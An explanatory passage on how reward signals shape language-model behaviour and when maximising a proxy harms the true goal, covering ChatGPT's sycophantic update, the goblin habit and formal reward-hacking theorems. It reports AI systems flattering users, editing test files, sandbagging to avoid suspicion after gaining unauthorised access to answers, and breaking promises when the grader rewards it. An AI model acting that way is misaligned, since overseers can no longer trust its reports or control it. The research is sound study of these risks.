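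## How have narrow training signals changed the behaviour of language models?

A language model writes its own text, whereas a feed can only rearrange existing posts. A habit that earns reward during training can therefore appear in any answer the model gives. Two of the best-documented cases come from OpenAI, which traced unwanted habits in ChatGPT to its training signals.

### What goes into the reward

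Once a model can predict the next word, developers train it to imitate a broad set of ideal answers (supervised fine-tuning) and then apply reinforcement learning. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the reward for ChatGPT combines signals for whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's written principles, and whether users like it. OpenAI says that each signal "has its quirks", and the choice and weighting of signals shape how the model behaves.

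In its simplest form, the combined reward for an answer is another weighted sum. A widely used algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) then compares several answers to the same prompt. The advantage of answer *i* is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma}$$

where *r*ᵢ is its reward, *r̄* the average reward of the group and σ the standard deviation. If four answers earn 3, 2, 2 and 1, their advantages are about 1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. Training makes the first answer more likely and the last one less likely, and adding ten points to all four would change nothing. As a result, any feature that is more common in the better-scoring answers tends to spread, whether or not anybody meant to reward it.

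The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) explains what the first three signals in this table capture and what they leave out. The last two have similar gaps.

| Signal | What it measures | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model trained on human comparisons | Which answer people tend to prefer | Errors that readers do not notice behind an authoritative tone or neat formatting |
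| AI judge | Which answer another model prefers | Whatever that model overlooks |
| Automatic check, such as a software test or a known answer in mathematics | Whether the final result passes | How the model got there, including lucky guesses and invented reasoning |
| Rubric (a list of criteria for a judge to apply) | Whether an answer meets each criterion | Anything that is not on the list |
| Thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons | Whether users liked an answer at the time | Whether it was true or did them any good |

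Automatic checks are the hardest of these signals to dispute, and they work well for mathematics and programming. But a checker that tests only the final answer gives a valid proof and a fabricated argument the same score if both end with the right number.

Written principles can cover matters that no automatic test can check, such as when to disagree with a user. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026 and used in training, mostly explains why Claude should act in certain ways, and reserves firm rules for some high-stakes cases. OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. To use either document in a reward, developers need a person or an AI judge to score how well each answer follows it, and that score is also a proxy.

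### A flattering update to ChatGPT

OpenAI's Model Spec explicitly discourages flattery, but on 25 April 2025 the company finished rolling out a sycophantic version of GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. This version praised users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

The update combined several changes, including new ways of using memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial by itself. One change was a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

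Two changes to a reward can each pass a test alone but cause a failure when combined. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the old reward scores a candid answer 0.10 above a flattering one. The thumbs signal reduces that lead by 0.06, and a second change reduces it by another 0.06. With either change alone, the candid answer is still ahead by 0.04. With both, the flattering answer leads by 0.02, so training pushes the model towards flattery whenever it compares two such answers.

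OpenAI's own tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good before the launch, and the small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but their concerns were mostly about tone and style, and OpenAI had no specific test for flattery. It launched the update because the test users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

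The A/B test was poorly suited to catching the problem because it relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. If users prefer a flattering model, it will do well on those measures for the same reason it did well in training. OpenAI had made a similar mistake with CoastRunners, when its benchmark for racing used the same score as the boat's reward. The expert testers at least judged the model by a different standard, their own sense of how it should behave.

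OpenAI published this explanation a week after the launch and called it an early assessment. The company gave no measurements and did not report retraining the model without the thumbs signal, so it is unclear how much that signal contributed. OpenAI has since added tests for flattery to its launch process and promised to hold back a model that behaves badly, even if its A/B results look good.

### Goblins

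*Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company's models began to use goblins, gremlins and other creatures more often in their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 per cent and "gremlin" by 52 per cent. Both words were still rare, so the rise caused little alarm. The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI looked for the cause.

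The model's mentions of goblins were concentrated in responses to users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality, which instructed the model to be playful and undercut pretension. This personality accounted for 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of its goblin mentions. Responses with the Nerdy personality therefore mentioned goblins about 78 times as often, on average, as responses without it.

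The instructions alone could have explained some of this, so OpenAI checked for a cause in training by comparing outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored the outputs with these words higher in 76.2 per cent of the datasets in the audit. Nobody had intended to reward the words, but they seem to have accompanied the playful style, and the signal rewarded both.

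The reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, but over the course of training, creature mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without them, though from a much lower starting rate without them. Responses without the instructions made up 97.5 per cent of the total, so even at a low rate they contained a third of all goblin mentions.

OpenAI thinks this also got worse because developers reuse some of a model's outputs as examples for later supervised fine-tuning. If those outputs mention goblins, the next model learns to mention them more even before any reward is involved. The fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins. Further investigation also found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, as well as frogs, though most of the frog mentions were legitimate.

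OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 was already in training by then. It never had a Nerdy setting, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 had. OpenAI therefore added an instruction to its programming tool, Codex, to suppress these mentions.

OpenAI did not report repeating the training without the Nerdy reward, which would be the most direct test. Still, the audit of the reward and the parallel rise in "goblin" with and without the instructions make its explanation convincing. The habit was also easy to track because the word can be counted. A tendency to agree too readily or to leave out bad news could spread in the same way, but searching for a keyword would not reveal it.

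### Predicting which habits will spread

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) suggests that developers can partly predict such changes before reinforcement learning begins. Its method, which borrows from population genetics, uses two quantities: how common a behaviour is after supervised fine-tuning, and how much better it scores than the alternatives. Suppose a share *p* of answers shows the behaviour, and these answers have an average advantage of *Ā*. In each batch of training, the behaviour's log-weight, which determines how likely the model is to produce it, changes by

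$$\Delta\theta = k\,p\,\bar A$$

where *k* is a constant that depends on how the developers train. Advantages within a group average zero, so if the behaviour scores *g* standard deviations above the alternatives, *Ā* is (1 − *p*)*g* and the change is *k p*(1 − *p*)*g*. For a habit found in 1 per cent of answers, *p*(1 − *p*) is about 0.01, compared with 0.25 for a habit found in half of them. The rare habit therefore gains ground about 25 times more slowly, even if the reward favours it just as strongly.

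This may help to explain why the goblins seemed harmless at first. It also suggests why reusing a model's outputs matters, because fine-tuning on them raises *p* before the next round of reinforcement learning. The *Beam Model Technical Report* compares such predictions with the results of 318 training runs and finds that the two quantities together predict changes in behaviour better than starting frequency alone. But someone still has to think of the behaviour first and find a way to detect it.

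### A legal model that stopped answering

In OpenAI's cases, the flawed signal was one of many. Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, tested a flawed signal as the whole reward. They trained Qwen3-8B, a fairly small open model, with GRPO on 16 kinds of yes-or-no legal questions. The reward depended only on how lawyerly an answer looked, not on whether it was correct. It was a weighted sum of the number of citations (weight 1), the number of legal terms (0.7) and the length in words (0.3), after all three were put on a common scale.

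The average reward rose from about −0.5 to 1.7 during training. On 320 new questions, the model changed as follows.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Gave a yes or no in the required form | 90.0% | 10.9% |
| Correct, out of all questions | 50.0% | 7.2% |
| Correct, out of those it answered | 55.6% | 65.7% |
| Average length in words | 107 | 193 |
| Citations per answer | 0.06 | 0.61 |

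The model was not very good at legal questions before training, but it usually gave an answer. After training, it mostly wrote legal-sounding prose without a conclusion, and the missing conclusions account for the whole fall in accuracy. The apparent improvement in the third row is based on about 35 answers, and the same figure fell on a smaller set of questions, so the improvement is weak evidence that the model kept its ability.

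There are two possible explanations for the missing conclusions. An essay scored the same with or without a conclusion, so the model may have learned not to give one. But each answer was also limited to 256 tokens (words or parts of words), and the instructions asked for the yes or no at the end. The reward rose with length up to about 308 words, which was more than the limit allowed. In the second half of training the average answer was 250 tokens long, so many answers probably hit the limit before they reached a conclusion. Sahoo and Shenk cannot tell which explanation is right, but testing the trained model with a higher limit would settle it.

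In either case, the reward encouraged useless behaviour. A bonus for correct answers would have made short ones competitive only if it were more than about 2, because "Answer: Yes" alone scored about −1.1, while the average answer late in training scored about 1.0. Sahoo and Shenk also suggest asking for the conclusion first and capping the reward for length at a point below the length limit.

The researchers also had trouble monitoring the problem. They designed one score to detect answers that merely looked impressive, but it depended almost entirely on length. After training, it was close to its maximum for nearly every answer, so it no longer distinguished good answers from bad ones. Another check tested whether citations were plausible. All 12 case names that it found in one set of the trained model's answers passed, including "Bowers v. Hardy", which resembles the real case *Bowers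 v. Hardwick*, and "Boxx v. Long", which appeared five times. Only a search of a case database could show which of these cases exist.

Few developers would use a reward this crude by itself, and the experiment covers only one model and one training run. It is better evidence of how a model can raise its score while becoming less useful than of how often this happens. Researchers have used much larger sets of experiments to study how the gap between score and quality grows during training.

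### From a single trick to a general strategy

A model can learn to flatter, mention goblins or pad its answers without learning how its output is scored. It may also learn a more general strategy of working out what the grader rewards and producing that. The grader is whatever process scores the model's output, such as a reward model or a set of software tests.

Some recent models appear to pursue high scores strategically rather than out of habit. *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, a 2026 essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, lists ways current systems routinely try to score well, including hard-coding the answers to test cases and playing down problems with their work. It calls this misalignment "still somewhat incoherent". In *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) note that developers have reported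 reward hacking in recent frontier models. One such report, on Anthropic's Claude Mythos, describes a model that gained unauthorised access to the correct answers to a task, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". METR, an independent evaluator, reported in August 2026 that a large group of OpenAI agents that had broken into another company's systems seemed mainly to be trying to learn how an evaluation was scored.

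*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, a 2026 conference paper, describes experiments in which researchers trained models in four deliberately flawed environments. Each had a different kind of flaw, such as a reward the model could tamper with or a task on which it graded itself. The models often learned to exploit the flaws without being told to, while their ordinary scores held steady or improved. Some of the shortcuts also spread through further training or became harder to remove.

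In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that a model that learns to cheat on its training tasks can go on to misbehave more widely. Hu and colleagues cite this work as evidence that reward hacking could generalise to sabotaging research. That would be a broader generalisation than a model mentioning goblins in conversations where they don't belong, because sabotage has little in common with cheating to pass a test.

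One proposed explanation is that a model rewarded for cheating learns to treat winning the grader's approval as separate from doing what was asked. This would also explain why it helps to use inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model during training that the shortcut is acceptable. The model may still take the shortcut and earn the reward, but it is no longer going against its instructions. According to *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), inoculation prompting reduces the wider misbehaviour but does not always prevent it.

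### Siding with the grader

Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research (a group that tests AI systems for deception and similar risks) and OpenAI, tried to measure reward-seeking, their term for a model acting on its beliefs about the grader. Reward-seeking is hard to see in ordinary use because pleasing the grader and helping the user usually require the same behaviour, just as hitting the targets and finishing the race did when the boat's targets all lay on the way to the finish.

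The researchers' solution was to change what the model believed. They trained it on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents that described, for example, a grader that rewards one style of programming and users who prefer another. They gave a second copy of the model the opposite beliefs. The documents described only what each party wanted and never showed an AI system acting on it, so the models had no behaviour to copy. If *R* is how often a model uses the style, the measure is

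$$\text{gap} = R(\text{grader likes it, users do not}) - R(\text{users like it, grader does not})$$

A positive gap means the model tends to side with the grader. The researchers often converted the rates to log-odds so that changes would still be visible in styles that were already very common or very rare.

Each part of this design solves a problem the team had encountered. When a model reads about the grader's wishes in its instructions, it may suspect a test. One model reasoned that it should follow the users because graders would reward that. If the documents describe only the grader's wishes, a helpful model may follow them because it assumes that users want the same thing. Giving the users and the grader conflicting wishes rules out that explanation.

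To check the measure, Højmark and colleagues first trained three models, each to please a known party: the grader, the user or OpenAI's leadership. The measure identified the right party in most cases. It failed for the model trained to please users, which still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four kinds of task, although less than before its training.

They then applied it to four saved copies of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, from different stages of a reinforcement learning run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. On matters of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks, later copies sided with the grader more than earlier ones did. This held on average across 14 kinds of programming task, whether the documents set the grader against the user, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. When the documents set two of the others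 against each other, the gap between those two changed comparatively little from earlier to later copies. A general improvement in learning from documents should have affected all the pairs, so this supports the view that training had made the grader in particular more influential.

In a second test, on honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, and then found that it needed the tool to finish its task. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and leadership that demands honesty. The other set described a grader that rewards honesty and leadership that demands finishing the task.

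| How often the model broke its promise | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early copy | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late copy | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late copy had broken its promise about as often before it saw any documents as it did when it believed that the grader rewarded finishing. The rate fell to 9 per cent when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, even though its developers' leadership supposedly wanted the task finished. In a second scenario, where the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying reports, the late copy again responded far more to its beliefs about the grader than the early copy did. A developer who tested only whether such a model keeps promises might conclude that it is honest, when its honesty depends on what it thinks the test rewards.

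The measure was also higher for models that had learned to cheat. Redwood Research had rewarded two models for passing software tests, and both learned to pass by editing the test files. On short programming tasks, the average gap in favour of the grader was 33 percentage points for the original gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, and 86 points for the version that had learned to cheat. For Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open model, the gap rose from 2 points to 15. The documents never mentioned editing test files, so the increase suggests that these models had learned more than how to edit them, although the effect on Kimi was small.

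It is unclear how far these results extend. The trend in o3 comes from one training run, and most of the tasks were short programming exercises, whereas developers now use such systems on long projects. The copies had no safety training, so the figures do not describe the version OpenAI released. Training on the documents may also have changed the models in unintended ways.

In a course project, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) applied the method to Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model whose developers published copies from before and after reinforcement learning with automatic checks. The result could mean that this kind of training does not always produce reward-seeking, or that the documents did not change the model's beliefs enough. Højmark and colleagues had needed to adjust their method extensively to get reliable results, and had warned that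 a negative result would be ambiguous.

Even a model that reasons about its grader may misjudge what the grader rewards. OpenAI found that, by the end of capabilities-focused training, its models' reasoning about tests and grading had in some scenarios become so elaborate that researchers struggled to tell whether a model thought it was in training. A model might correctly recognise a test of its alignment but wrongly conclude that passing meant following every instruction, including dangerous ones. So reward-seeking can cause problems even if the real grader rewards the right behaviour.

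### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

Training on many different tasks may encourage reward-seeking, even though it should make narrow tricks less useful. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues present a mathematical framework for why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

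A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose the model makes 1,000 attempts in each round of training, divided equally among some number of environments. Each environment has its own trick, which appears in 10 per cent of attempts there and is useless elsewhere. Reasoning about the grader appears in only 1 per cent of attempts, but it helps in every environment, and what the model learns about it in one environment carries over to the others. Assume that both raise the reward equally.

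| Number of environments | Attempts in each | Attempts per round that reinforce any one trick | Attempts per round that reinforce reasoning about the grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 100 | 10 |
| 10 | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| 100 | 10 | 1 | 10 |

With one environment, the local trick gets ten times as much reinforcement as reasoning about the grader, but with 100 environments that reasoning gets ten times as much as any single trick. If the reasoning started out in only 0.1 per cent of attempts, the two would get equal reinforcement at 100 environments instead of 10. *Physics of RL*, an earlier toy model, found a similar relationship, in which enough variety made up for a lower starting frequency of reward-seeking.

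The calculation assumes that reasoning about the grader transfers perfectly across environments, which may not be true of real models. It also favours any other strategy that transfers, including honestly trying to do what the user asked. That strategy earns as much reward as reward-seeking except where the grader is flawed, so the outcome should depend on how many environments have flawed graders as well as on how varied the environments are.

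The standard remedy for a model that has learned the wrong thing is to add training tasks on which the wrong behaviour scores badly. For example, a model that puts goblins in every metaphor would lose reward on tasks that call for plain prose. But Højmark and colleagues point out that a model that had learned to work out what each grader wants would write plain prose on those tasks and lose no reward, so the added tasks might not correct it.

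## When does maximising a proxy make the real goal worse?

Some of the proxies described so far did harm and others worked well. To find out why, several researchers have built small mathematical models of a system that maximises a proxy. The models leave out much of what happened in Hanoi or at OpenAI, but they let us identify exactly which assumptions lead to harm.

### Why omitted features fall to their minimum

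*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes the world as a list of features that people value and always want more of. Each feature has a lowest possible value, and because resources are limited, only some combinations of features are possible. The designer can include only some of the features in the proxy. A system then changes the world step by step until the proxy reaches its maximum.

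Their example is a content feed with four features: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. The goal is the sum of all four. Users' attention and screen space are limited, so the squares of the four features can add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is very hard, so the designers use revenue plus engagement quality as the proxy. The table shows one course the system might take, with invented starting values and a minimum of zero for every feature.

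| Stage | Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 3 | 6 | 7 | 4 | 17 |
| Early | 4 | 4 | 5.5 | 6 | 8 | 19.5 |
| Later | 6 | 6 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 12 | 19 |
| End | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

The first trades improve the goal because raising revenue from 1 to 2 uses 3 units of the budget, while lowering well-being from 7 to 6 frees 13. Trades near the end make it worse because raising revenue from 6 to 7 uses 13 units, while lowering well-being from 2 to 1 frees only 3. The goal would be highest, at 20, with every feature at 5, but the system continues past that point because the proxy can still increase. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own simulation, the goal ended below its starting value whichever two features they put in the proxy.

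They prove that full maximisation always drives the omitted features to their minimum. Suppose the system has settled in a state where diversity is still above its minimum. Lowering diversity slightly does not affect the proxy, which ignores it, but it frees some of the budget. The system can spend this on a little more revenue, which raises the proxy, so the proxy was not yet at its maximum. The same argument applies to every other omitted feature.

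The proof assumes that more of any feature takes more resources, that the proxy rises with each feature it includes, and that small changes in a feature have small effects on resource use. It doesn't depend on how the system searches. It also doesn't involve the goal, so it applies however much people care about what the designer left out of the proxy.

For the same reason, the theorem does not show that the outcome is bad. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell remark that the outcome "may not even be suboptimal". The philosopher Sven Neth gives an example in *Against Proxy Optimization* with two features, *x* and *y*, whose sum can be at most 5. The goal is *x* + 2*y* and the proxy is *y* alone. If neither feature can be negative, maximising the proxy sets *y* to 5 and *x* to 0, which also gives the goal its highest possible value, 10.

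Neth also points out that the proof covers a proxy that correlates with the goal but isn't part of it. If people care only about *x*, the proxy is *y*, and both need the same resources, then maximising *y* drives *x* to its minimum, however closely the two were correlated before.

### Worse than the best, or worse than before

To find out when the outcome is harmful, Neth works through a second example with two features, such as happiness (*x*) and beauty (*y*). Neither can fall below zero, and the affordable combinations satisfy

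$$2^x + 2^y \le 20$$

The goal, *x* + *y*, reaches its maximum of about 6.64 when both features are about 3.32. Suppose only happiness is easy to measure, so the proxy is *x*. Starting from (3, 3), the system might proceed as follows.

| Happiness *x* (the proxy) | Beauty *y* | Goal *x* + *y* |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 |
| 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

The system first uses up the spare budget, which helps. After that it can raise happiness only by giving up beauty, and each unit of beauty it gives up adds less happiness than the one before. The last step gives up one unit of beauty for 0.08 of happiness. The goal ends at about 4.25, down from 6 at the start.

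If the system starts at (2, 2), maximising the same proxy leads to the same final state, but the goal rises from 4 to 4.25. Neth therefore measures two losses. The first is how much lower the goal is in the final state than in the best achievable state, which is about 2.4 from either start. This is also the value of learning the true goal and maximising that instead. The second is how much lower the goal is in the final state than in the starting state, which is 1.75 from (3, 3) and −0.25, a small gain, from (2, 2).

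Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proposed a condition for harm that Neth calls Compactness. It holds if, for every level of the goal, however low, all the states that are within the budget and reach that level lie in a limited region. Going far enough in any direction then either exceeds the budget or pushes the goal below that level. The condition is checked without the features' minimum values. It holds in Neth's example because happiness cannot exceed about 4.32, so a large enough fall in beauty always outweighs any gain in happiness. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that when Compactness holds, maximising any proxy that omits a feature can make the goal arbitrarily bad, provided the omitted feature's minimum is low enough. For example, if beauty had a minimum of −100, the goal would end at about −96.

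Neth objects to the proviso. Compactness holds from both starting points, yet from (2, 2) the proxy does no harm, because beauty cannot fall below zero. If it could fall to −1, the goal would end at about 3.3 and the same proxy would be harmful. The theorem establishes only what would happen if the minimum were low enough, so designers still need to know whether the minimum in their problem is that low.

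Neth's other objection is that Compactness excludes any goal with a limit on how bad things can get. Suppose we rescale *x* + *y* to lie between 0 and 1, without changing which states are better than which. The system still moves from (3, 3) to the same worse state, but Compactness no longer holds. The exclusion makes sense for the theorem, because Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell asked when the harm could be unlimited, and it can't be if the goal has a lowest possible value. But the harm can still be great, and a designer would want a condition that covers such cases.

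Neth proposes two replacements.

| Condition | What it requires | What follows at the proxy's maximum | Start at (3, 3) | Start at (2, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compactness | Going far enough in any direction breaks the budget or pushes the goal below any chosen level | The goal can be arbitrarily bad if an omitted feature's minimum is low enough | Holds | Holds |
| Minimal Balance | In every best affordable state, some omitted feature is above its minimum | The goal falls short of the best | Holds | Holds |
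| Actual Balance | Some omitted feature is above its minimum now, and every affordable state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present | The goal is worse than at the start | Holds | Fails |

The replacements also require less knowledge of the goal. Compactness depends on the goal's numerical values, while Actual Balance requires only a ranking of states from better to worse, and Minimal Balance requires only knowing which states are best.

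Minimal Balance is easy to accept but gives a designer no reason to avoid the proxy, since almost everything falls short of the best. Actual Balance does give a reason, but it comes close to assuming its conclusion. The theorem shows that the omitted feature falls to its minimum, and the condition is that any such state is worse than the present. Actual Balance is still useful because a designer can check whether the proxy omits anything whose complete neglect would make things worse than they are today, however much the proxy improved. Follow-up appointments were such a feature for the English eye hospital, but it is hard to name one for a program that labels photographs.

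Neth thinks Actual Balance is plausible because the world is somewhat well rounded and things are often the way they are for a reason. This argument seems right for a school or hospital that people have spent decades improving. It is less convincing when the feature the proxy omits is in a poor state, or when the starting point is an untrained program that does nothing useful.

### How far the premises hold

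The theorem's most demanding premise is that giving up some of an omitted feature always frees some of the budget for raising the proxy. This premise fails when features support each other. For example, if unhappy users leave a platform and advertising revenue falls as a result, a system that maximised revenue would keep well-being above its minimum, but only as far as doing so raised revenue.

The system must also be able to change the omitted features, which an image classifier, for example, cannot do. Events outside the system's control may keep a feature from collapsing. Neth accepts this but thinks it unwise to rely on such events always preventing a collapse.

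The model covers only proxies that leave features out. A proxy can instead include every feature but weight them wrongly, as when a taxi's reward includes both punctuality and comfort but gives punctuality too much weight. The theorem does not apply in that case, because there is no omitted feature to sacrifice.

Finally, the results describe where the system ends up once the proxy is at its maximum, but not how long that takes or what happens on the way. In both tables the goal improved before it declined, so a process that stopped early would have done some good. Neth notes that no general statement about the speed of the decline is possible without further assumptions about how the system searches. Experiments can help to show how the damage varies with optimisation pressure.

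Asking whether a system makes things "worse than before" can also mislead, because things would have changed without it. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, compare a system's results with what would have happened if nobody had deployed it. In their example, the state of the world is a position on a grid, with one location that people want to be near and another they want to avoid. Past human effort has brought the world fairly close to the good location. Staying at the starting position would be worth about 4.1 on average, and people's further efforts would raise this to about 7.8. A system that achieved 5 would therefore improve on the starting position but still do harm, because people would have done better without it.

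They also propose a way to distinguish a mishap from a catastrophe. Their second reference point is the value of a simple course of events unrelated to what people want, such as choosing a position at random at every step. On the grid, this value is 0. The degree of catastrophe is the share of the gap between the two reference points that the system destroys, so a result of 5 loses 2.8 out of 7.8, or 36 per cent. A robot that knocks over a vase loses almost nothing on this scale. The researchers chose indifference rather than the worst possible outcome as the reference point because people usually worry that a system with a flawed objective will ruin things as a side effect, not that it will try to ruin them.

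### Proxies that can never mislead

A cautious designer might look for a proxy that is safe at every stage, so that no improvement in the proxy could ever make the goal worse. Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call such a proxy unhackable. A proxy is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) > J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{goal}}(\pi) < J_{\text{goal}}(\pi')$$

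where *J* is the expected total reward. An unhackable proxy may treat two policies as equal when the goal does not, or the other way round, but it never reverses a ranking.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable as long as the robot has only two options for each room, to clean it or not. This is because whenever the proxy ranks one set of clean rooms above another, the first set contains at least as many rooms.

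Ignoring differences in importance can also be safe or unsafe, depending on how large they are. If the attic is worth 1, the bedroom 1.5 and the kitchen 2, a proxy that counts the rooms equally is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3, the same proxy is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom (worth 2.5 together) above cleaning the kitchen alone. As a rough rule, a designer can leave out details if the omitted details together matter no more than any single detail that remains.

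The proxy is no longer safe once the robot can act at random. Suppose one robot cleans only the kitchen every day, while another has a 50% chance each day of cleaning only the attic and otherwise cleans nothing. The owner prefers the first, which cleans one room a day instead of an average of half a room. The proxy that counts only the attic and bedroom scores the second higher, with an average of 0.5 against 0.

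Skalse and colleagues prove that a proxy is hackable, meaning that a change of policy can raise the proxy score while lowering the real one, unless it ranks all policies exactly as the goal does or gives them all the same score. The simplest version of the argument uses mixtures of policies. If a proxy is unhackable and does not score every policy the same, it shares a best policy and a worst policy with the goal, so we can rescale both rewards to give the best policy 1 and the worst 0. Suppose a third policy then scores 0.7 on the goal and 0.4 on the proxy. An agent could instead toss a weighted coin at the start, following the best policy with a probability of 55 per cent and the worst otherwise. This mixture scores 0.55 on both rewards, so switching to it from the third policy raises the proxy score and lowers the goal score. Any gap between a policy's two scores allows such a mixture,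 so an unhackable proxy must match the goal on every policy after rescaling.

That argument works only if the agent remembers its coin toss. Skalse and colleagues use a different proof to extend the result to policies without memory, and to any set of policies in which the probability of each action can vary at least slightly. One such set is all the policies that come close to maximising the proxy, so ignoring the bad policies does not help.

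Restricting the robot to a finite list of policies helps, because there is then some unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the goal, with one exception. The designer can find such a proxy by gradually changing the true reward and stopping when two policies that it ranked differently first tie. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds the exception as a small correction. The proxy may not exist if the policies all lie on one line when one plots how often each of them takes each action in each situation, because a reward can then only rank them in one order or the opposite order.

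The same work extends the impossibility result to an agent that plans with a learned model of its environment. The model acts as a proxy, and unless it ranks all policies correctly or ranks them all equally, it puts some pair in the wrong order. Many of these reversals are too small to matter, so the paper also bounds their size. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and in each prediction of the next state, the model's probabilities are off by at most 0.001 in total. With a discount of 0.9, the highest possible total reward is 10. If the model reverses two policies, their totals differ by at most 0.1 either in the real environment or in the model. Small errors matter more when the agent plans further ahead. With a discount of 0.99, the limit is 10 out of a possible 100.

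A proxy can also be hackable without ever being hacked. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" because it counts reversals that training would never encounter. For example, a dishwashing robot's reward would give no credit for a policy that solved climate change and left the dishes dirty, but no robot will discover that policy while learning to wash dishes. The theorem shows that designers cannot get a complete guarantee from the proxy alone. It does not show how often proxies fail, and almost every proxy that works well in practice is hackable in this sense.

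### Proxies that correlate with the goal

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines a proxy in a way that is closer to how designers choose one. A designer usually has some ordinary behaviour in mind, such as the way people drive, and picks a measure that tracks the goal under that behaviour. The paper calls this behaviour the base policy. A reward counts as a proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward across the situations and actions that the base policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when a policy trained on the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy does.

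The definition sensibly excludes two cases from hacking. One is a reward that is the opposite of the goal. Maximising it would lower the true reward, but it was never a reasonable proxy, and the correlation requirement rules it out. The other is a proxy that leads to mediocre results, as long as they are no worse than before.

The cleaning robot shows how the two definitions differ. Suppose the base policy cleans each room on a random half of all days, for an average of 1.5 rooms. The proxy that counts the attic and bedroom has a correlation of 0.82 with the number of clean rooms. A robot that maximises this proxy will clean at least those two rooms, so there is no reward hacking, even though the proxy is hackable in the stricter sense once the robot can act at random. If the base policy instead cleans each room on 90 per cent of days, the average is 2.7 rooms and the correlation is still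 0.82. But a robot that maximised the proxy and never cleaned the kitchen would then clean only two rooms, which is worse than the base policy. As with Neth's two starting points, whether maximising the proxy helps or harms can depend on how good the base policy already is.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the definition in five simulated tasks. In one, a few autonomous cars help regulate traffic among human drivers. The goal is to keep total commuting time low, and the proxy is average speed, which is normally higher when commutes are shorter. Cars trained on the proxy learned to block the on-ramps to a motorway. Traffic on the motorway then moved freely and average speed rose, but the cars on the ramps never reached their destinations.

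Of the other proxies, one left out the political cost of pandemic restrictions, one put the cost of insulin ahead of a diabetic patient's health, and one was a small reward model used in place of a larger one. The last rewarded a tomato-watering robot for standing in a sprinkler, where all the plants appeared to be watered. The table gives the true reward in each case, and higher is better.

| Task | Base policy | Trained on the proxy | Trained on the true reward |
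|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | Not tested |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 8.54 |

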